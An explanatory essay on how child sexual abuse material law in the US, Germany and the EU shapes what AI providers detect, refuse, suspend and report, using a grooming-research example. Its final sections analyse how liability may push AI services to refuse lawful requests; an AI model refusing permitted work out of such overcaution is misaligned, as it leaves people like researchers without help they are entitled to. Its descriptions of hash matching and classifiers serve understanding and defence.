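# How liability for child sexual abuse material shapes what AI providers refuse

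## How AI services detect, refuse and report child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that shows the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. Creating or possessing it is a crime in the United States. Companies that offer generative AI to the public try to keep CSAM out of their training data, stop their models from producing it, and detect it when users upload it. They also have to decide how to handle a much wider set of requests that concern child sexual abuse but involve no such imagery. A provider's refusal line is the boundary it sets between the requests its system will serve and those it will not. CSAM law affects where providers set that line, and people disagree about whether the law makes them too cautious or leaves them too careless.

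Suppose a university researcher is building a tool to warn children about grooming, which Google describes as befriending a child online to bring about sexual contact or an exchange of sexual images. She pastes several hundred messages between adults and children into a chatbot and asks it to mark the ones that should have raised an alarm. The provider sees little beyond the messages and what she says about herself. If it serves the same request from an offender who wants to learn how to groom, its model has helped someone harm a child. If it refuses the researcher, her tool arrives later or works worse, and some children go without a warning. The provider can also close her account or name her in a report that reaches the police. A wrongful flag is a detection that leads to either action against someone who did nothing criminal.

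### What counts as CSAM

US federal statutes use the older term "child pornography". *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) avoids the term because "pornography" implies consent, which a child cannot give. According to the paper, the federal definition covers only visual depictions. These include images made with a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell from those, and "morphed" images, altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in such conduct.

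AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI. Some of it shows children who do not exist, but *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) notes that the models that produce such images have commonly been trained on real abuse imagery. The rest shows identifiable children, including known victims of past abuse, child actors, and children the maker knows personally. By August 2025, 45 states had laws that address AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to a count cited in OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026).

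The researcher's transcripts are text, so they contain no CSAM under the federal definition. A provider may still act on them. Since 2024, US companies have had to report the online enticement of children as well as CSAM, and a transcript can be evidence of enticement. Providers' own rules also cover more than the imagery defined in the statute. OpenAI prohibits sexual roleplay involving minors, and Google acts on sexual cartoons of minors.

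### Where a provider can intervene

Developers can first detect CSAM in the training data, before the model exists. They gather this data in bulk, much of it from the public web, and some of it is illegal. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes removing CSAM from the company's training data, so that the model does not learn to produce such images, and reporting any confirmed material.

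Amazon's filtering has produced by far the most reports. Companies in the United States send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organization, through its CyberTipline. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, Amazon AI Services filed more than 1.1 million reports that year about potential CSAM in training data, out of 1.5 million reports with any link to generative AI. Pfefferkorn wrote in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* in January 2026 that all of Amazon's roughly 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 came from comparing training data with known CSAM, and that none concerned AI-generated material. Much of the press had mistaken the figures for that period for a surge in AI-generated images. Amazon had set its matching to be over-inclusive, and it acknowledged a high percentage of false positives.

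Amazon told Engadget that it knew of no case of its models generating CSAM, and that scanning training data cannot supply the detail that consumer products can (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). NCMEC found nothing in the reports that investigators could act on. A file in a training set has no user attached, so unless the developer discloses where the file came from, there is nobody to suspend or investigate.

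Developers train their models to decline requests that sexualize children, and a deployed model does so as it responds, with no human involved. Providers also run classifiers, which are separate models trained to estimate whether a new text or image belongs to a prohibited category. Classifiers can check both what the user sends and what the model is about to return. Google lists both kinds of protection for its generative products and says it tests models for child safety before launch.

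A service must decide separately how to respond to a classifier's result. OpenAI offers developers a moderation tool with a category for text about sexual content involving minors, and its *Build with child safety in mind* suggests using the result to block the content, send it to a human reviewer, or act against the account. The researcher's transcripts could well score high in such a category because they contain the messages her tool is meant to catch.

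The remaining place to intervene is the upload, where the provider can compare a user's image or video with a list of known CSAM before the model responds. This is called hash matching. It is the oldest of these techniques and produces most of the reports for which a breakdown exists.

### Known material and new material

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. An exact hash is always the same for identical files, and in practice a match means that the upload is a copy of a file on the list. For a perceptual hash, the program uses how the picture looks, so similar pictures have similar hashes. It counts two hashes as a match if they fall within a set distance of each other, which lets it recognize a known image that someone has resized or compressed. The operator chooses the distance, and a larger one matches more unrelated files, as it did at Amazon.

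Hash matching finds an image only if somebody has already looked at that image, judged it to be CSAM and put its hash on a list. NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to use them. Google also checks each hash itself before using it, according to Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*. One advantage of hash lists is that companies can hold them without holding the images.

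Hash lists don't include newly taken photographs or newly generated images. Detecting these requires a classifier, which is trained on confirmed examples and estimates whether a new file is CSAM. Because an estimate is weaker evidence than a hash match, Google has specialists confirm each new find before reporting it. Jasper describes systems built to recognize innocent pictures, such as a child in the bath, and avoid flagging them. Once reviewers confirm a new image, its hash can be added to a list so that every later copy is treated as known material. NCMEC now keeps a list specifically for AI-generated CSAM.

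Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 (about 84%) came from hash matching and 2,018 (about 13%) from its classifier for new CSAM (Anthropic, 2026). At Google in 2022, roughly 90% of reported imagery matched previously identified CSAM. These shares cover only what the systems caught, so they don't measure how much new material is in circulation. The amount of AI-generated material is growing. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds child sexual abuse images and has them removed, counted 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025.

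### The path of one flagged upload

AI companies' reports now enter the same system that handled Google's report in a case predating today's chatbots. According to Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software found that images Wilson had attached to emails matched images that Google employees had earlier viewed and classified as child pornography. Without opening Wilson's files, Google reported them to NCMEC, which forwarded them, also unopened, to a police task force in San Diego. An officer there opened them without a warrant, then described them in detail to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the officer had needed a warrant to view the files and reversed the decision allowing the evidence.

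Companies still differ on whether an employee reviews material before they report it. Google reviews all newly identified CSAM before it acts. The D.C. Circuit (2026), another appeals court, noted that CSAI Match, the tool Google uses to match known videos, sometimes sends a report with no human review. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper recommends that a person review what automated systems detect before a provider reports it.

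The difference matters to the police as well as to the user. Under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government, investigators may repeat a search that a private company has already made, but they may not go beyond it. Courts have treated NCMEC as an arm of the government under this rule. Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff and platform employees. They found that NCMEC no longer vets a file unless the company has confirmed that a person viewed it or that it was publicly available. Without that confirmation, many police agencies seek a warrant before opening the file, although two other appeals courts had allowed officers to open such files without one. A company that skips the review saves staff time and spares employees exposure to the images, but it delays the investigation.

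Meanwhile, OpenAI bans the user immediately. Google may show a warning, restrict some services or disable the account, depending on how serious it judges the matter, and it will consider up to two appeals.

A provider must report child sexual abuse material once it has actual knowledge, meaning real awareness of the facts, but no law requires it to search for it. The company largely decides what goes into the report. OpenAI recommends identifying the account, attaching the file and any prompt, giving the time and likely location, and stating whether the content appears to be AI-generated. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. One user or image can lead to several reports, so these figures are not counts of people.

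NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all of them from companies. Its analysts label files by content and by the apparent age of the child, and its software recognizes files they have already labeled, so that staff can concentrate on new ones. The analysts also try to work out where the user is and which police agency should receive the report. NCMEC classes a report as a referral if it has enough detail to act on, and as informational if it has too little detail or concerns a viral image that many others have already reported. In 2025 NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

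NCMEC largely has to determine for itself which images are AI-generated. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff categorized more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted reports had marked just over 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Investigators trying to find a child in an image need to know whether the child is real.

Most reports then go to other countries, since 77% in 2025 concerned uploads by users outside the United States. Domestic reports go to federal agencies or to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children, which may investigate, pass the case to local police or drop it. Grossman and colleagues cite estimates that between 5% and 7.6% of the reports sent to the task forces lead to an arrest. They explain that officers cannot simply discard weak reports, because a report of a single uploaded image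 that leads to a child being abused at home can look almost the same on paper as one that leads nowhere.

### Refusing, suspending and reporting

A provider can take any of these steps without the others. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for all kinds of violations, and sent NCMEC about 15,000 reports. OpenAI bans people who try to get its models to write stories that sexualize minors, but says it reports those accounts when apparent CSAM is involved. OpenAI both bans and reports people who request CSAM itself, even if the model refuses and no image exists.

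If an AI service refuses to help the researcher with the transcripts, she doesn't get an answer, but she knows immediately and can do the work by hand or with another tool. No outsider learns of the refusal. The provider itself decides what its product will refuse to do.

The provider's contract with a user allows it to suspend her account. Suspension can cut her off from her other work on the service and, at a company like Google, from her email and stored files. She can get the account back if she appeals successfully.

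Reporting is the step that the law requires once a provider knows of an apparent offense. A report gives the user's name and files to people with the power to search her home. Google promises to reinstate an account after a successful appeal, but it makes no such promise about a report it has already sent.

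## What the law punishes providers for and what it does not

Under federal law, a US provider has to know about CSAM before it commits any of the offenses it is likely to face, and it does not have to go looking for the material. A provider therefore does not commit a crime just because a user gets an illegal image past its filters. This means CSAM law is not strict liability (liability that does not depend on what the accused knew or intended), although people often describe it that way. The law does carry heavy penalties, and it has no general exception for people who handle CSAM for a good reason. By contrast, a provider that refuses, suspends or reports the wrong person faces little liability. The result is a liability asymmetry, in which the law punishes providers far more heavily for doing too little about CSAM than for acting against the wrong person.

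### What a provider has to know

For a company that handles other people's files, the central offenses are in section 2252A of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The section applies to any person, including a corporation, who knowingly transports, receives, distributes, sells or possesses CSAM. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court interpreted "knowingly" in the neighboring section 2252 to require proof that the defendant knew both that the material was sexually explicit and that it showed a minor. So a developer that unknowingly downloads some abuse images among billions of pictures from the web has not committed the possession offense, but it does if it finds the images and keeps them for its own use.

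People who film or photograph real children in sexually explicit conduct face something close to strict liability. Under section 2251, most federal courts do not make prosecutors prove that the producer knew the child's age, since someone who meets the child can check. But section 2251 covers using a minor in sexually explicit conduct to make an image, which poorly describes what an AI company does when its model responds to a prompt. A company that did violate it would pay a fine, according to the copy in UNODC's *Database of Legislation*, a United Nations collection of criminal statutes.

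A harder case is a company that knows its image model sometimes produces CSAM but has not seen any particular example. Courts treat willful blindness as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, which requires that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Carelessness and recklessness do not meet that test. Section 2252A therefore probably does not cover a company with mediocre filters, but it might cover one whose managers tell staff to stop opening complaints about its image tool.

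The federal definition of CSAM, in section 2256(8), covers both lifelike computer-generated images and altered images of identifiable children. Under section 2252A(c), a person accused over computer-generated images has a defense if they can prove that nobody used an actual minor to produce them, but this defense is not available for altered images of identifiable children. The wording predates generative AI and leaves open whether a model trained on real abuse imagery "uses" those children each time it makes a new picture.

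Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider with actual knowledge of an apparent violation to report it "as soon as reasonably possible." Reportable violations include the main CSAM offenses, enticement, and child sex trafficking, which Congress added in 2024. If a provider learns that someone is planning such a crime, it may report it but does not have to. Under section 2258A(f), providers do not have to search for violations. A provider breaks the law only if it knowingly and willfully fails to report, so overlooking an image or honestly misjudging someone's age is not an offense.

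Until 2024, the maximum fine was $150,000 for a first failure to report and $300,000 for a later one. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, raised both amounts and tied them to the size of the service. A provider with at least 100 million monthly active users can now be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for each later one. For smaller providers, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. A single fine could bankrupt a start-up but would matter little to a large AI company. Fines accumulate, however, so a large company that knowingly ignored 1,000 reportable uploads could in theory owe almost $1 billion.

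The grooming transcripts that the researcher wants help with are text, so a provider that analyzes them possesses no CSAM, whatever her motives. If she turned out to be an offender, prosecutors could convict the provider of helping her only by proving that it meant to help. But if the provider's staff read the messages and recognized enticement, they would have to report it, and the report would name the researcher as the account holder, even though the crime was somebody else's.

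### No exception for good reasons

Once a person knows they have CSAM, their reason for having it hardly matters. Nothing in section 2252A exempts scientists, journalists, safety testers or companies that build detection tools. People who come across CSAM and deal with it properly have one narrow defense to the possession offense, in section 2252A(d). The accused must have had fewer than three images. They must also have acted promptly and in good faith, either destroying the images or reporting them to a law enforcement agency and giving it access, without keeping a copy or letting anyone else see them.

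A company that finds 50 abuse images in a dataset has too many to use this defense. An employee who finds one and shows it to a manager also loses the defense, because somebody else has seen the image. The defense doesn't apply to receiving, distributing or producing CSAM.

Red-teamers test a model by trying, with permission, to make it produce prohibited output. These rules make testing for CSAM particularly difficult. If an image model generates CSAM during a test, the tester has deliberately caused it to make an illegal image and knowingly possesses that image, and the company's permission is no defense. The UK, the EU and some US states have adopted or considered exemptions for testing, but US federal law has no general one.

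The U.S. Code sets a prison term of five to 20 years for most offenses under section 2252A. Possession alone carries up to 10 years, or up to 20 if an image shows a prepubescent child or one under 12. Producing an altered image of an identifiable child in order to distribute it carries up to 15 years. These are the terms for a first conviction, and they rise steeply for a second.

Employees and executives who took part in the crime can go to prison, and the company can be fined. The general federal sentencing statute caps a company's fine at $500,000 for each felony, or at twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. The basic $500,000 maximum for knowingly possessing CSAM is therefore lower than a large provider's maximum fine for failing to report it. Providers have much more to fear from the prison terms, the forfeiture of equipment used in the crime and the effect of a conviction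 on their business than from either fine.

Victims can also sue under section 2255 of the U.S. Code's *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), which covers anyone who was a victim of one of the listed crimes while a minor and was injured as a result. They can recover actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs, and a court may add punitive damages. Congress abolished the time limit in 2022. If a collection of images shows 200 identifiable victims, the fixed damages alone could reach $30 million. Section 2252A(f) separately allows anyone "aggrieved" by an offense to sue for damages or an injunction. Both claims require a violation of the criminal statute, so the plaintiff must also prove knowledge.

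### How the law protects removal and reporting

An internet company facing such a suit will usually raise Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 before the court reaches the merits. The section's best-known clause bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts have relied on this clause to dismiss CSAM suits against platforms, including suits under section 2255. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the clause blocked most of two victims' claims. But the court let them pursue a claim that the company was slow to report their images to NCMEC after it knew about them, because the duty to report does not depend on treating the company as a publisher.

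Section 230 does not protect providers from federal prosecution. Subsection (e)(1) preserves enforcement of every federal criminal statute and names the chapters on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. Section 230 does make it much harder for state prosecutors and private plaintiffs to hold providers liable, at least when the material came from a user. Whether it also covers what a company's own model generates is disputed.

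Another part of Section 230, subsection (c)(2), shields providers from damages when they restrict access, in good faith, to material they consider obscene or otherwise objectionable, "whether or not such material is constitutionally protected." A parent who loses an account over a lawful family photograph would therefore have to show that the provider acted in bad faith or broke a promise in its contract, and most providers' contracts promise very little.

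Section 2258B of the U.S. Code, *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, protects providers, their directors and their employees from civil claims and criminal charges for carrying out their reporting and preservation duties. This is a safe harbor, a rule that protects specified conduct from prosecution or suit if set conditions are met. A provider loses this protection if it commits intentional misconduct, acts with actual malice, recklessly disregards a substantial risk of physical injury, or acts for a purpose unrelated to these duties.

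Those exceptions do not include negligence, so a company that carelessly reports an innocent user keeps its immunity. The statute therefore does little to discourage mistaken reports by companies. Congress did include a negligence exception in 2024, when the REPORT Act gave similar protection to NCMEC's contractors and to victims who report images of themselves. A victim who is careless in reporting images of her own abuse can therefore lose her immunity.

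The same part of the law gives US providers their clearest permission to hold CSAM. A company must preserve the contents of each report for a year, up from 90 days before the REPORT Act, and may keep them longer to reduce online child exploitation. This permission covers material the company has reported, but it does not allow a tester to create new material.

Providers need no safe harbor for refusing requests because, discrimination law aside, nobody has a general right to an answer from a chatbot. A business customer might negotiate a contract that guarantees some level of service, but that contract normally includes the provider's usage rules.

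### AI-generated images of children who do not exist

US law distinguishes between images of real and imaginary children because of the First Amendment. *Child Pornography* (Cohen, 2008), written for Congress, explains that the Supreme Court has held that the amendment does not protect obscenity, and does not protect child pornography even when it is not obscene. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court based the exception for child pornography on the harm to the children in the pictures. Making the images requires abuse, selling them pays for more of it, and each copy prolongs the victim's injury.

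In 1996 Congress banned computer-generated images that only appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because images made without real children did not cause the harm described in *Ferber*. It left in place the ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, which nobody had challenged. Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute, receive or possess an obscene depiction of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The section covers drawings and cartoons, and the child need not exist.

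Obscenity has a three-part test. An average person applying community standards must find that the work appeals to a prurient interest in sex, the work must depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Juries decide this case by case, so a company can't write the test into a filter with any precision. Section 1466A is not on the list of violations that providers must report, so a provider doesn't have to report an obscene cartoon. It may have to report a photorealistic image, because such an image can also meet the definition of CSAM in section 2256(8).

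The leading case on AI-generated images is now the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg*, decided on August 25, 2026. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated CSAM. Police traced the account to Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such images to a child under 16. They allege that he made the images on his own laptop with Stable Diffusion, an image model, but concede that the images depict no actual child.

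The district court dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court agreed. Both relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not punish a person for merely possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court refused to extend that right to images of real children because Ohio was trying to protect the victims. The appeals court had to decide whether obscene images of imaginary children fell under *Stanley* or *Osborne*.

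Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the full opinion. Prosecutors argued that offenders could use virtual images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that photorealistic fakes make it harder to prosecute people who possess real CSAM. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. It had left room for evidence of "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government mostly repeated its 2002 arguments. The judges looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. They expressed misgivings about applying the 2002 precedent to current image models, but did so because lower courts must follow the Supreme Court.

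The charges for production, distribution and transfer to a minor all stand. Someone who generates an obscene image at home may have a right to possess it in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and still face five to 20 years in prison for producing it. The ruling also leaves intact the ban on possessing images of real children.

This decision gives a company very little protection. The right in *Stanley* belongs to a person at home and doesn't extend to a data center. The Supreme Court has also held, in decisions the appeals court quoted, that a right to possess obscene material at home gives nobody else a right to sell it, deliver it or ship it across state lines. A hosted image service is in the supplier's position. It also can't count on the concession the government made about Anderegg's images, because some of its millions of users will upload a photograph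 of a neighbor's child, and the altered pictures that result fall outside *Free Speech Coalition*.

Even the protection for individuals may not last. Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset, so demand for AI-generated images might feed demand for real ones. That would make the harm to victims considered in *Osborne* relevant again, although the record in this case was too thin to decide the point. Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also want the law revisited. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the scale of AI-generated CSAM justifies reconsidering the reasoning of 2002, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, calls on the Supreme Court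 to clarify the law.

### Germany

German prosecutors also have to prove intent, but a weaker form called conditional intent can be enough for aiding and abetting. A person has conditional intent if they foresee that a crime may happen and accept that possibility. A US court applying the *Global-Tech* test would require more than that.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI providers are criminally liable for CSAM their users generate. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analyzed a scenario in which a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and uses it to generate CSAM. They then changed the facts one at a time, such as by putting the model in an app or weakening its content moderation, and resolved their disagreements in joint sessions.

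In their reading, the user is the main offender, and the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. That person could be an independent developer, a researcher who published the model, or a company's legal representative. Only individuals can commit crimes under German law, but a separate statute on regulatory offenses allows fines of up to €10 million against a company whose leaders commit an intentional crime.

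A charge of aiding and abetting is unlikely to succeed if the provider's content moderation safeguards are state of the art and reduce the risk of misuse to a tolerable level. Weak or missing safeguards suggest that the provider accepted the risk, as does a decision to skip them because they cost too much. For a model that people download, the safeguards must be up to date when the user downloads it, which could be years after publication. For a hosted model, the test applies again to every request. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues nevertheless advise providers to prefer hosting, because a host can improve its safeguards or shut the service down.

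A written rule against CSAM gives a provider little legal protection. If the terms of use forbid users to generate it, prosecutors can cite the clause as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk. A company that relies on such a rule without enforcing it through refusals and monitoring may have made its position worse. Hosting the model abroad does not rule out prosecution in Germany, because German law covers certain CSAM offenses committed anywhere, by anyone.

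The rule for stored material is closer to the American one. A provider that unknowingly stores CSAM in its users' histories is not liable, but once it learns of the material, it must remove or block it without delay.

All of this is interpretation, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a generative AI provider. As a precedent, they cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers had used the service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year. The conviction may well influence executives more than its reversal when they decide how cautious a model should be.

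### The EU's ban on systems without adequate safeguards

The EU has gone further and regulates the AI system itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 5(1)(bb) to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. A company may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to generate or manipulate CSAM. It also may not offer a general-purpose system if two things are true:

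- Generating CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Authorities look at what the system can foreseeably do and what the provider has done about it, and they do not have to prove that the provider knew about any image. This still isn't strict liability, since a provider with adequate safeguards does not violate the ban when a determined user gets an illegal image out of its model. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent CSAM or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Its examples include data cleaning, filters on prompts and outputs, and refusal training.

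A user violates the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating such material, so generating it by accident is not a violation. The ban also makes an exception where national law recognizes a defense for people who act with legal authority, which can include police work and some testing.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, hundreds of times the maximum US fine for a single failure to report. The ban also applies to American companies that offer their systems in the EU. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers wherever they are established, and *AI-Generated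 CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, interprets it the same way.

It is unclear how strictly authorities will enforce the ban. Each member state appoints its own authority, and a week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Commission's guidelines are still in draft, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that the consultation on them runs until January 8, 2027. Until then, a provider has to guess what "adequate" means, and it could lose 7% of its turnover if it does too little.

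The new article does not limit how many lawful requests a provider's safeguards may block. The preamble justifies the ban as a proportionate restriction on free expression, partly because the ban requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures, but that gives no legal claim to a researcher whose request a chatbot refuses. A wrongly reported user is better protected in the EU than in the United States. The preamble requires misuse reporting to comply with EU privacy law, and a serious breach of the EU's data protection rules can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its turnover, whichever is higher.

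### Penalties for each kind of mistake

The prison terms below are for a first US conviction. The basic maximum US fine for a company is $500,000 per felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

| What the provider does | Who can prosecute or sue | Maximum consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowingly distributes or receives CSAM (US) | Federal prosecutors; victims, unless Section 230 blocks the claim | 20 years in prison for individuals, with a five-year minimum; company fine; $150,000 or actual damages per victim, plus possible punitive damages |
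| Knowingly possesses CSAM (US) | Same | 10 years, or 20 if the child is prepubescent or under 12; company fine; same damages |
| Knowingly produces or distributes obscene images of children who do not exist (US) | Federal prosecutors | 20 years, with a five-year minimum; company fine |
| Knowingly and willfully fails to report (US) | Federal prosecutors; possibly victims, after *Doe 1 v. Twitter* | $850,000, then $1 million for each later failure; $600,000 and $850,000 for providers with under 100 million monthly users |
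| Does not search for CSAM (US) | Nobody, under section 2258A | None |
| Accepts the risk that users will generate CSAM (Germany) | German prosecutors | Prison for the responsible individual, with a lower maximum than the user's; company fine of up to €10 million |
| Offers a system that foreseeably generates CSAM, without adequate safeguards (EU) | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
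| Reports an innocent user (US) | The user, but only after proving malice, intentional misconduct or another exception in section 2258B | Damages if an exception applies; otherwise none |
| Suspends an innocent user (US) | The user, if the provider acted in bad faith or broke its contract | Damages, usually limited by the contract |
| Refuses a lawful request | Nobody, under CSAM law | A lost customer |

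## The case that the law makes providers refuse and report too much

Companies that carry other people's words and pictures usually lose little by blocking something lawful. If the law punishes them for letting unlawful material through, they will tend to block some lawful material too. Legal scholars call this collateral censorship, and developed the idea for booksellers and internet companies long before chatbots existed. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) applies similar reasoning to CSAM reports, arguing that US law gives companies strong reasons to report anything that might be CSAM and almost no reason to check first. If the same reasoning holds for AI providers, they will refuse many lawful requests, including the one from the researcher with the grooming transcripts.

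### Collateral censorship

*Free Speech and Hostile Environments* (Balkin, 1999) describes collateral censorship as what happens when the government holds a company liable for someone else's speech and the company has the power to block it. In an early example, *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in the shop, even if the bookseller didn't know its contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too.

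As a remedy, the Court required prosecutors to prove some degree of knowledge. The federal CSAM statutes already require that, so anyone who makes this argument about AI has to explain why the requirement hasn't solved the problem.

A company that knows about one illegal item can still block a great deal of legal material around it. In 2002 Pennsylvania passed a law that required internet service providers to block child pornography websites once the state had notified them. Providers could be prosecuted for failing to block those sites, but the law had no penalty for blocking legal ones as well. A federal court struck the law down two years later in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert*, finding that providers had blocked more than a million innocent websites while trying to block fewer than 400. Many websites share one numerical address, and some providers had blocked whole addresses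 because their networks could do that easily.

Kreimer (2006), in *Censorship by Proxy*, argues that governments go after intermediaries because intermediaries are easier to find than speakers and less willing to fight. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, attributes this unwillingness to how little intermediaries gain from the speech they carry. An author may earn money or recognition from a book, or simply want people to read it. The company that carries the book gets only a small part of that benefit, so a penalty too small to silence the author may be enough to make the company drop the book.

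The researcher's chatbot provider is in a similar position. It collects the same subscription fee whether or not her tool works, and the children the tool would warn pay it nothing. Unlike a bookseller, an AI provider has its own model write the answer, and a court might treat that answer as the provider's speech. Wu's point about incentives would still apply, since most of the benefit of a good answer goes to other people.

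### When refusing costs less than helping

A short calculation shows how cautious such a provider would be. Let L be what the provider expects to lose if it serves a request that turns out to be illegal. Let C be what it loses if it refuses a lawful one. If the probability that a request is illegal is p, serving it costs p × L on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p) × C. Refusing is therefore cheaper whenever

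p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that serving an illegal request costs a provider $1,000,000 in liability (L) and refusing a legal one costs it $10 in lost business (C). The provider then refuses any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being illegal. If two of 100,000 similar requests are illegal, serving them all would cost $2 million and refusing them all would cost just under $1 million, so the provider refuses 99,998 legal requests to avoid serving two illegal ones. If C were $1,000, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,000 and the provider would serve them all. Cutting L to $10,000 and leaving C at $10 would have the same effect, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of L to C.

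Turning away 99,998 people may still be the right decision. If the other two requests would lead to the abuse of two children, most people would accept a lot of inconvenience to stop them. The provider's line is too cautious only if its own ratio of L to C is higher than society's. People who think the law causes over-refusal believe the provider's ratio is higher, because penalties make it pay for some of the harm it enables, while it pays nothing for the harm done by a delayed safety tool. Their opponents reply that providers rarely pay for the harm to victims either.

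L is also easy to overstate, because it's the expected loss, not the maximum fine. If serving an illegal request costs the provider $1,000,000 only one time in 1,000, then L is $1,000, and with C at $10 the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. In the United States, a provider that unknowingly helps an offender usually hasn't committed a CSAM offense. For a request about text, such as the researcher's, most of L probably comes from bad publicity and lawsuits, not criminal penalties for CSAM. The formula shows how a provider would respond to a given L, but not how large L is.

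### Why the rule favors fixed lines

A fixed line is a rule that makes a provider refuse a request regardless of the user's stated purpose, credentials or context. A provider could instead ask a researcher for her university's ethics approval and a description of her project, and have an employee read both. Suppose this check takes $50 of staff time, while refusing her costs the provider only $10. The check can save the provider at most $10, so the provider would lose at least $40 by doing it.

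Suppose one in every 1,000 people who say they are researching grooming is an offender. To get the risk down to 1 in 100,000, even a free check would have to catch 99% of the offenders while letting the real researchers through. If C were $1,000, the same group would already be very close to the threshold, and a weak check would be enough.

Exceptions also shift blame toward the provider when something goes wrong. If an offender gets help by lying to a chatbot, the provider can say that the offender defeated its safeguards. But if an employee approved the offender's application, a victim's lawyer will use the record of that decision, with the employee's name on it, against the provider. The employee may also have read the material, which would give the provider actual knowledge of it. A provider avoids these risks by treating everyone the same, and it gets no legal benefit from correctly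 approving a genuine researcher.

A provider that would lose $200,000 a year by refusing a child safety organization can afford to check the organization's credentials carefully. If liability drives refusals, we should therefore expect providers to negotiate exceptions for large customers and apply fixed rules to students, small charities and everyone else who pays by the month.

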